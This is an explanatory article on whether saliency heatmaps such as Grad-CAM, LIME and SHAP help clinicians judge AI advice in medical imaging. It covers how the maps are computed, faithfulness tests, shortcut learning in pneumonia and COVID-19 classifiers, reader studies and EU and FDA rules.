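# Do faithful explanations help the people who use them? Saliency maps in medical imaging and the problem of highlighting everything

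## What saliency maps show, and what faithful and actionable mean

A saliency map, or heatmap, colours an image to show how much each region contributed to a model's output. In medicine it usually comes with a suggested diagnosis. For example, a doctor opens a chest X-ray, and the software suggests "Pneumonia" and overlays a red patch, fading through yellow into blue, on the lower part of the left lung. The suggested diagnosis is the AI advice, and the patch is an explanation of it. A separate calculation produces the patch once the model has its answer, and the answer would be the same without it. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed similar screens to 85 doctors and medical students to test whether explanations helped them.

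Heatmaps are the most widely used form of explanation in radiology, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists. They became common well before there was any evidence about their quality. The review cites a survey of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 offered some kind of explanation, and one formally measured how good the explanation was. Researchers still disagree about whether heatmaps help the people who read them, partly because "good" can mean at least four properties that a map can have or lack independently.

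### From pixels to a flag

Pneumonia fills the small air spaces of the lung with fluid, which shows up on an X-ray as a hazy white area that radiologists call an opacity. An image classifier is a very long formula that takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs a number, with no built-in concept of an opacity.

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) is a well-known example. It shrinks the film to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through a network of 121 layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of earlier layers. Filters near the start respond to edges and simple textures, and those near the end respond to more complicated shapes. Every filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the film. The last layer multiplies the average of each feature map by a learned weight and adds the results to get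 a single score, *s*. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), then converts the score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88.

The network's weights come from training on 98,637 films, which were labeled by software that searched radiologists' reports. Training does not restrict the network to the lungs. If films from a hospital with many pneumonia patients carry a particular marker in the corner, the marker predicts the label, and the network can learn to use it. A shortcut is a feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

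To turn a probability into a diagnosis, somebody has to pick a threshold. When the probability exceeds it, the system raises a flag, meaning that it reports the finding as present. Lowering the threshold misses fewer cases but flags more healthy people. *When Explanations Lie*, a 2026 tutorial, trains a small pneumonia classifier on children's X-rays. The classifier caught 98.7% of the pneumonia films in the test set but also flagged 31% of the normal ones. A system like that raises a fair number of false flags, and each one can come with a heatmap, just as the true ones do.

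### How Grad-CAM draws the patch

The maps in Kayser and colleagues' study came from Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. The method starts from the network's final feature maps, because these respond to the most complex patterns and still keep some information about where each pattern lies. Call the *k*-th map *A^k* and the pneumonia score, before the sigmoid, *y*. For every cell of every map, the method computes a gradient: how fast *y* would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all *Z* cells gives each map a single weight:

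$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A positive weight means that the pattern pushes the score towards pneumonia, a negative weight that it pushes the score away. The method then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together, and replaces every negative total with zero:

$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result, *L*, is a small grid of numbers. Software enlarges it to the size of the X-ray, turns the numbers into colours and lays them over the image.

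Suppose a network has only two final feature maps, each a grid of 2 by 2 cells. The first responds to haze and has a weight of 0.5. It holds a 4 in the lower left cell, a 1 in the lower right and zeros elsewhere. The second responds to clear, healthy lung and has a weight of −0.4. It holds a 3 in the upper left cell, a 2 in the lower right and zeros elsewhere. The weighted totals are −1.2 in the upper left, 0 in the upper right, 2 in the lower left and −0.3 in the lower right. Setting the negative totals to zero leaves colour only in the lower left cell.

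Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because they want only the features that count in favour of the class in question. They found that without this step the maps sometimes spread beyond the right object. But the step also hides information from a doctor. In the example, the clear lung lowered the score, but the map doesn't show that the model used it.

The grid is also coarse. It measured 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and the final maps of the network in Kayser and colleagues' study are 7 by 7. On a film 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers a square 32 pixels across. The whole heatmap is enlarged from 49 numbers, and the enlargement produces its smooth contours. The number that a method assigns to a pixel or region is its attribution. *When Explanations Lie* rescales the attributions separately for every map, so a weak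 map can look as intense as a strong one, and red marks the highest value on a film even if that value is low.

How closely the map matches the class score depends on the network. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, for networks that average their final feature maps and pass the averages straight to the output layer. CheXNet is such a network, and Rajpurkar and colleagues used class activation mapping for their heatmaps. In these networks, the map's weights are those of the output layer, and averaging all the map's cells, including the negative ones, gives the class score. When there are more layers between the feature maps and the output, Grad-CAM's weights are a linear approximation of what those layers do. Researchers have also applied Grad-CAM to vision transformers, a newer type of network that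 divides the image into patches. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested it on breast MRI scans alongside six other ways of making a map.

### Gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP

The oldest of the common methods, described in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel and uses its absolute value as the pixel's attribution. It needs no feature maps and only one backward pass through the network. The map marks the pixels where a tiny change would move the score most, which are not quite the same as the pixels that produced the score.

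Occlusion tests how much a model relies on part of an image by covering that part. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A region mattered to the model's prediction if covering it made that probability drop sharply.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides many regions at once. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and make many copies of it with random sets of patches greyed out. They run the classifier on every copy, then fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions,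 and the user sees only the most important patches, up to ten in the paper's image example.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) sets out a calculation that reveals the features of an input one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected output, and averages that change over every order in which the features could appear. The resulting attributions add up exactly to the difference between the output for this image and the model's average output. An image with *M* regions has 2^*M* combinations to try, so in practice software estimates the attributions from a sample. One way to do this is to run LIME's regression with different weights.

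These methods can disagree about the same film because they define "contributed" differently. Rajpurkar and colleagues show a patient with pneumonia in two places, the left lower lobe and the right upper lobe. Suppose that either opacity alone is enough for a probability of 0.9, and that hiding both lowers it to 0.1. An occlusion map made with a small square marks neither opacity, because hiding one leaves the other visible and the probability stays at 0.9. SHAP gives each opacity 0.4 because it averages over the orders in which they could be revealed, and each adds 0.8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. Neither map is wrong about the model, but a doctor who saw only the occlusion map could easily conclude that the model had ignored the disease.

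### Faithful, plausible, correct, actionable

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, using terms they credit to earlier authors. They were writing about language software, and Kayser and colleagues are among those who rely on the distinction. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model used to reach its output, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. Poolpol and colleagues set a demanding standard for heatmaps, which should identify all the regions that substantially influence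 the output and no others. Researchers usually test this by altering the marked regions and recording how the output changes.

Kayser and colleagues use "explanation correctness" to mean how far the clinical content of an explanation is true of the patient, whereas faithfulness is about how well the explanation matches the model. They had three radiologists rate explanation correctness on a scale from 1 to 7. A heatmap has little clinical content, amounting to something like "the pneumonia is here", but that content can still be true or false.

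Wang, Karaman and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, list actionability as one of five elements of interpretability. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, tie it to decisions that people would not have made otherwise. But a map that leads a doctor to drop a correct diagnosis also changes a decision, so for heatmaps in a clinic it makes sense to define an actionable explanation as one that lets its user make a better decision than they would have made without it. Whether a map is actionable then depends on both the map and its reader. The same highlighted patch can help a junior doctor who had missed the opacity and do nothing for a radiologist who saw it at once.

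The opening case can show that the four properties don't always occur together. The AI advice is "Pneumonia" in every row of the table below, and the details are invented.

| The model used | The map marks | The patient and the doctor | Faithful | Plausible | Correct | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity in the left lung | The opacity | Pneumonia there; the doctor had missed it and now sees it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
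| Opacity in the left lung | The opacity | Pneumonia there; the doctor had already seen it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hospital marker | The marker | Healthy lungs; the doctor rejects advice they would have accepted | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Hospital marker | Opacity in the left lung | Pneumonia there; the doctor had missed it and now sees it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shadow of a partly collapsed lung | The shadow | No pneumonia; the doctor accepts the advice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
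| Hospital marker | Faint opacity behind the heart | Pneumonia there; the doctor sees nothing and ignores the map | No | No | Yes | No |

In the fourth row, the map marks diseased lung but the model used the marker. This turns out well for this patient, but it should still worry a hospital because the next patient with the same marker may have healthy lungs. The review for radiologists points out that nobody can distinguish such a map from a faithful one by looking at it. The situation is plausible, since *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) cites earlier work on a set of brain scans in which the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the data unrelated to the tumour. A heatmap that marks the tumour therefore doesn't establish what a model trained on those scans used. For the same reason, *Do Saliency Maps Fail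 Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heatmaps in mammography, scores how well a map finds the cancer and then tests separately whether the map is faithful and whether the classifier relied on the cancer.

### What a doctor can do with a map, and how studies measure it

A doctor given a model's advice and a heatmap can accept the advice, reject it, look again at some region, or order another test. Ribeiro and colleagues had the first two in mind when they argued that doctors can use their knowledge of a disease to judge a model's reasons. A patch over a visible opacity is a reason to accept the advice, one over a marker is a reason to doubt it, and one over a part of the lung that the doctor passed over quickly is a reason to look again. If the region still looks ambiguous, the doctor might order an X-ray from the side; Rajpurkar and colleagues cite evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses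 need one. A diffuse map, which colours most or all of the film, gives no reason to choose any of these actions over the others, even if it is perfectly faithful.

Reader studies measure the results of such choices by having clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under different conditions and comparing their answers with a reference. In Kayser and colleagues' study, each participant read 80 chest X-rays in four blocks of 20. One block showed the AI advice alone, one added a Grad-CAM map, one added a written explanation, and one added both. For each X-ray, participants saw some patient background and a single suggested finding, and answered "Not present", "Maybe present" or "Definitely present". Three experienced radiologists supplied the reference answers. The researchers varied the order of the blocks so that fatigue would not disadvantage one kind of explanation. They also told participants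 that each block used a different AI model, although the classifier was always the same. This kind of design measures acceptance and rejection of the advice well, but it captures a second look only through the resulting answer and does not capture a decision to order another test.

Kayser and colleagues set the accuracy of the advice at 70%, low enough to give participants a reasonable number of mistakes to catch. In a block of 20 films at that rate, 14 come with right advice and 6 with wrong advice. A doctor who accepts all of it scores 14 out of 20. A doctor who rejects 4 pieces of right advice and catches 4 of the 6 wrong ones also scores 14. Overall accuracy cannot distinguish the two doctors, so researchers also report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, which the first doctor shows six times and the second twice. Rejecting right advice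 is under-reliance, which the first doctor never shows and the second shows four times. Separating the two is especially important for heatmaps, because a map that merely makes people more inclined to agree will raise accuracy when the advice is right and lower it when the advice is wrong. If most of the advice in a study is right, overall accuracy can still go up.

The block with advice alone isolates the effect of the map. Comparing doctors who have advice and a heatmap with doctors who have no AI mixes the effect of the advice with that of the map, and Kayser and colleagues name two earlier studies that showed readers visual explanations without examining what the explanations added. Kayser and colleagues mainly wanted readers who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, on the grounds that decision support is most useful to clinicians who are not experts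 in the task. The results for these readers may not hold for task experts (clinicians trained in the very task studied).

A good result in a reader study is not evidence that the maps are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap marks random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing and make better decisions, although the marks have nothing to do with how the model works. A similar system for X-rays would colour the lungs when its advice is right and a corner of the film when it is wrong. Nobody could build that system without already knowing the diagnosis, but a weaker pattern would also help users. If a system's maps merely tend to look more convincing on the films it gets right, users will make better decisions with them, whether or not the maps are faithful.

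## The case that heatmaps let clinicians check an AI system

Supporters of heatmaps usually argue that a doctor who answers for a diagnosis should be able to check the AI advice behind it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* sets out this view at length. Radiologists stay professionally accountable for their judgments, even where hospitals and manufacturers share the legal liability. Yet a classifier's output resembles a pathology report that reads, in full, "Malignant, confidence: 94%." A surgeon who received that report would phone the pathologist to ask what was on the slide. A radiologist can't question a classifier in the same way, so supporters want the software to show at least where on the film the evidence lay. If the heatmap highlighted a label or a wire, that would be "an immediate red flag", however accurate the model is overall.

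A good test score cannot replace this check, because a shortcut that works on the training films usually also works on test films from the same hospital. One of the review's examples is pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays, and some classifiers have learned to recognise the drain. Such a classifier scores well on a test set full of treated patients, but it can miss patients in the emergency department who have no drain yet and most need to be flagged.

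Developers often start from the view that heatmaps let clinicians check an AI system. Watanabe, Ketabi and colleagues (2022) write in *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology* that explanations win the trust of radiologists, patients and regulators, help to verify a model's conclusions and expose its biases. They trained a network to draw heatmaps that resemble the path of a radiologist's gaze, which makes the maps plausible but not necessarily faithful to how the model reached its conclusion. They did not measure the quality of the explanations.

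### Pneumonia models and hospital markers

Two studies of shortcuts provide the best evidence for this view. The earlier one, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films, 1.2% of the NIH films and 1.0% of the Indiana films. A model could therefore do well on a mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH films just by recognising the hospital.

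The researchers measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model scores a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. Ranking the mixed films only by which hospital they came from gave 0.861. A network modelled on CheXNet and trained on films from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the mixed films, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone, 0.733 on the NIH films alone and 0.815 on films from Indiana.

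To test whether the network was relying on which hospital a patient came from, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how unevenly the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new films from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
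| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better a film's hospital of origin predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on films from the hospitals it was trained on. It did worse on films from Indiana, although those figures are imprecise because only 39 of the films showed pneumonia. This experiment, which didn't use heatmaps, is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut.

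The heatmaps in the study came from a different network, which the researchers trained to identify the hospital each film came from. It recognised 99.95% of the NIH films. Its maps divide each film into 49 cells. In a sample of 100 NIH films, an average of 35.7 cells per film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and on some films all 49 were. A plain map would have coloured most of the film, so for their example images the researchers subtracted the average score from every cell. Suppose 48 cells score 5 and one corner cell scores 8. The average is about 5.06, and subtracting it leaves 2.94 in the corner and slightly less than zero everywhere else. On the real films, the adjusted maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right.

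Besides the token, the films carried other clues to where they were taken. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the films themselves.

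### COVID-19 models and everything outside the lungs

Heatmaps contributed more to the findings of *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). Early in the pandemic, several groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken positive films from one source and negative films from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a classifier from 408 positive films, gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative films from the NIH. Its predictive performance fell by half on films from hospitals in Valencia.

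To see why, they made heatmaps with a method called expected gradients, which compares a film with a selection of reference films, in this case COVID-negative ones. The software changes each reference into the film in small steps and adds up, for every pixel, how much the score responds at each step. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers that label left and right, arrows drawn on the published figures, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

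DeGrave and colleagues then checked the maps by editing the films. They swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative film. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative film, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive film, which divides them by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders up to the top corners of a film, where they tended to be on the positive films, also raised the model's score.

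The study also shows a weakness in the obvious alternative to heatmaps, which is to test a model on X-rays from another hospital. Some shortcuts work at both hospitals. A network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray in a new hospital as well as in the old one, so if more men than women have the disease in both places, a model that uses sex to predict disease will pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to use explainable AI before a model reaches the clinic. However, they found the problem with patient sex by training separate networks to predict it, not from a heatmap.

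### Who found the faults

In both studies, the researchers who found the fault had built the models themselves. They could compare maps from many films, look up where each film came from, and rerun the model on edited films. A doctor on duty has only one film, one map and a few minutes.

Even so, some of the COVID-19 maps would have given a doctor good reason to doubt the advice. On one positive film, for example, the map marked only the diaphragm. On another, it marked both the lungs and the side marker. A doctor can't tell from such a map whether the marker contributed a little or nearly everything, and DeGrave and colleagues could settle this kind of question only by swapping markers.

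Heatmaps may also fail to reveal a shortcut to the doctors who most need to know about it. When the classifier that recognises chest drains reads a treated patient's film, its map marks the drain, but the doctor already knows that the patient has a pneumothorax. An untreated patient's film contains no drain, so the classifier may not flag it. If the software draws maps only for flagged films, the doctor reading that film will get no map.

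Some shortcuts, such as the sharpness of a film, belong to the whole image, so a heatmap has no particular place to mark them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers built to detect one kind of shortcut each. These classifiers detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the films of positive and negative cases in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset.

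The evidence therefore supports the view better for people who choose and monitor AI systems than for a doctor deciding about one patient. Clinicians do both jobs. The review for radiologists recommends that they examine a product's explanations before their hospital adopts it, and tell the developer when a model seems to rely on implausible features. Someone who looks through a few hundred maps for that purpose is doing much what DeGrave and colleagues did, and could well find the same sort of fault. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names this fault, shortcut learning, as a major reason why a systematic review found a lack of clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19 a year into the pandemic.

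### What users ask for

People who work with medical AI often say they like heatmaps. In *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms*, Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine staff at Portal Telemedicina, a Brazilian remote-diagnosis company: two executives, three developers and four technicians who carry out the tests. The company was building a model to flag unreadable heart tracings before patients left the clinic, so that those who lived far away would not have to come back. The interviewers showed everyone a heatmap, a corrected version of the tracing for comparison, and a model card, a one-page summary of a model's purpose, data, accuracy and limits.

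All nine found the heatmap useful, and almost all thought it was the best choice for the technicians. One wanted to show only the heatmap, reasoning "the less information, the better". But most thought the model card was better suited to executives and to clinicians who use a model for diagnosis. This weakens the case for heatmaps somewhat, since diagnosis is where supporters most want them. The technicians also had a different task, finding the faulty part of a tracing and repeating the test, which is easier than judging whether a model reasoned well.

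Nine people at one company are a small sample, and none was interviewed as a diagnosing doctor. Lucic and colleagues also cite earlier interviews in which doctors, other health workers and policymakers preferred explanations they could question in conversation to static ones. A preference is weak evidence of benefit. The interviewees worried that some doctors already left their work to the AI, and a tool that people like could make that worse. Lucic and colleagues planned a long-term study to see whether heatmaps improved the technicians' work.

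### What regulators ask for

Official guidance supports checking AI systems but does not prescribe heatmaps. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device, whether or not it provides explanations. According to the review for radiologists, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles on transparency in June 2024. Under these principles, manufacturers should tell users what a device is for, how well it performs, where it fails, what data it was built on and, "where appropriate", how the model works. The principles are not binding, and a good model card would cover most of this information.

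The European Union's binding AI Act classes many AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk. Manufacturers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The fuller text in *Article 14 human oversight* adds that they must be able to override the output and interpret it correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". A heatmap could be one of those tools, but the article doesn't name any. Its clause on automation bias would count against a heatmap that made doctors more likely to agree with wrong advice.

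The Act also contains a right to explanation, but it does not give doctors the explanations that supporters of heatmaps want. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right belongs to the person affected by a decision, who can ask the organisation using the system what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III and, according to the review for radiologists, does not apply to medical devices.

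Most of these requirements do not yet apply to imaging software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that manufacturers need were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules, including those on transparency and oversight, now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to explanation is not among the postponed provisions in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, so it still applies from 2 August 2026, although the rules that classify the systems it covers do not apply until December 2027.

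The duties could also be reduced before they take effect. Under the July amendment, the European Commission may limit them where product law already gives equal protection. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would further ease the burden on medical devices by moving them to a different section of the Act's list of products, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025).

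### Three claims to test

The view that heatmaps help a doctor check an AI system's advice on a single image depends on three claims. The first is that doctors who see the advice with a map answer correctly more often than doctors who see the advice alone. The second is that doctors who see maps should reject more of the wrong advice, especially when the map marks a shortcut. A trial in *JAMA* created this situation with deliberately biased models. The third is that maps bring trust into line with reliability, which means widening the gap between how often doctors accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

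The second and third claims can hold even when the first does not. Another doctor might read a block like the earlier one, with 20 films and right advice on 14 of them. Without maps, she accepts 13 pieces of right advice and 4 of wrong advice, so she answers 15 films correctly. With maps, she accepts 10 and 2. She now catches four errors instead of two, and the gap between her acceptance rates grows from 26 percentage points to 38. But she answers only 14 films correctly, because most of the advice was right and her added caution led her to reject three more pieces of it. A map can also raise a doctor's accuracy without helping her catch any of the system's errors, if it draws her attention to opacities she had missed.

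## The case that heatmaps fail because they misreport the model

A doctor who rejects a model's advice because its heatmap marks a corner of the film assumes that the model used the corner. If the map is wrong about the model, she may throw out a correct diagnosis. She may also accept a wrong diagnosis because an unfaithful map happens to mark lung that looks diseased. *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives both mistakes as reasons to check that a method is faithful before asking whether its maps look sensible. On this view, heatmaps have failed clinicians because they misreport the model, and faithful ones would help.

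Researchers can't easily test directly whether a heatmap misreports the model, because nobody knows exactly what the network used in a given image. Instead, they alter the network, the image or the training, and check whether the heatmap changes as a faithful one would.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers. They then redrew the heatmap for a photograph and compared it with the original heatmap. They went on to randomise the next block of layers, and continued through 17 stages until nothing the network had learned was left. A faithful map should change a great deal as this happens. If it stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned.

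When the researchers destroyed parts of the network, Grad-CAM maps and plain gradients changed, but maps made with guided backpropagation did not, however much of the network was destroyed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed the test.

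Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The method resembles the expected gradients that DeGrave and colleagues used on COVID-19 films, but it usually starts from a single black image. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps long after most of the network was random, although the positive and negative attributions were scrambled almost at once. The outline remained because the method roughly multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness. Suppose a bright rib pixel has a value of 200 and a gradient of 0.3, while a dark lung pixel has a value of 10 and a gradient of 0.5. Their attributions are 60 and 5. Random weights might change the gradients to −0.4 and 0.2, and the attributions to −80 and 2. A colour scheme that ignores the sign would highlight the rib in both maps.

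Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps, so someone choosing a heatmap method by eye could pick one that does little more than trace outlines in the image.

In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit, as it did for a properly trained network. If a map stayed the same when a network was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

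Failing these tests is weaker evidence against a method than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, which would make their maps similar. Guided backpropagation passed when the study used pictures built with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them.

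### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Deletion tests measure faithfulness more directly. The software ranks the patches of an image by their attribution, removes the highest-ranked ones first, and records the model's confidence after each step. Suppose a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9. If removing the top 5% of patches lowers this to 0.4, and removing a random 5% lowers it only to 0.88, the map has highlighted something the model relied on. The overall score is the area under the confidence curve, and a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first.

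The difficulty is deciding what counts as removing a patch. A scan with a black square in it resembles nothing in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall because of the square rather than because of what it hides. Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the method of removal matters, using 116 test scans from their breast MRI study. They replaced patches with an extreme black, an extreme white, or the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which makes a vision transformer skip a patch altogether. The table gives the deletion areas for three of their methods and for removing patches in random order.

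| Replacement for a patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Every method scored about the same as random order with black patches, but all three were clearly better than random with attention masking. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM designed to be more faithful, therefore looks useless or respectable depending on the replacement. Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of methods changes with the replacement, but the evidence is weaker at the top of the ranking. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which combines gradients with the network's attention weights, swap places there by margins well within the uncertainty of the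 estimates. The classifier was also right on only 57% of the scans. Poolpol and colleagues reasonably reply that a map should be faithful to a poor model too, but they leave open whether the same methods would score best on a better one.

One way to avoid the black-square problem is to delete the highlighted pixels from all the training images and train a new network on what remains. If the pixels mattered, the new network should do badly. Poolpol and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of this kind, in which several methods performed about as well as random rankings of the pixels.

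The choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of test. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, compared 11 methods on three networks, using everyday photographs and ten sets of medical images, including CT, ultrasound and microscopy. It combined six measures of faithfulness, localisation and stability into an average rank. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, came first on a conventional network and near the bottom on a vision transformer. Grad-CAM came first on the transformer. Occlusion came first on the third network, which had the same basic design as the transformer but had learned to match pictures with captions. Grad-CAM's average rank also varied with the type of image, worsening on the conventional network from 2.67 on photographs to 7.78 on CT images.

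Given results like these, a hospital can't assume that its product's maps are faithful just because the same method did well elsewhere. The benchmark also left out chest X-rays, because their labels were too unbalanced, and all images that the models got wrong. Maps for wrong answers are the ones a doctor most needs to be able to trust, and Kowsar and colleagues acknowledge that they are clinically relevant.

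### Retraining the network

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same X-rays produce different networks, often with nearly the same accuracy. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) checked whether two such networks yield similar heatmaps. They tested eight saliency methods on two public sets of chest X-rays, one labelled for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. They compared the maps using a similarity index that runs from 0 (no shared structure) to 1 (identical images).

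On the pneumothorax films, the twins' maps scored between 0.176 for SmoothGrad and 0.643 for XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole regions. For comparison, the researchers trained two copies of a U-Net, a network that learns from radiologists' outlines to trace a disease directly. The two U-Nets' outputs scored 0.976. On the pneumonia films, XRAI scored 0.836, higher than the 0.802 for the comparison network, RetinaNet, which learns to draw boxes around the disease.

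Arun and colleagues also ran three other checks. They repeated the comparison between networks of different designs, scrambled the weights as Adebayo and colleagues had done, and measured how well each map located the disease. The table shows the films on which each method passed, using the lower threshold where the study set two.

| Method | Finds disease better than an average outline | Changes when weights are random | Similar on a retrained copy | Similar on another design |
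|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
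| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

All eight methods failed at least one check, but the checks don't all measure faithfulness. XRAI's maps were the most repeatable, but they also changed too little when the network's weights were randomized. An edge detector would show the same pattern because its output doesn't depend on the network. Some of XRAI's repeatability may therefore come from the X-ray image rather than the network.

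Guided backpropagation passes the scrambling test in Arun and colleagues' study but fails it in Adebayo and colleagues' study. Arun and colleagues required a map to differ from the original, after scrambling, at least as much as the maps of two unrelated films differ from each other. This test is easier for a method whose maps all look alike, because a small change is enough to pass.

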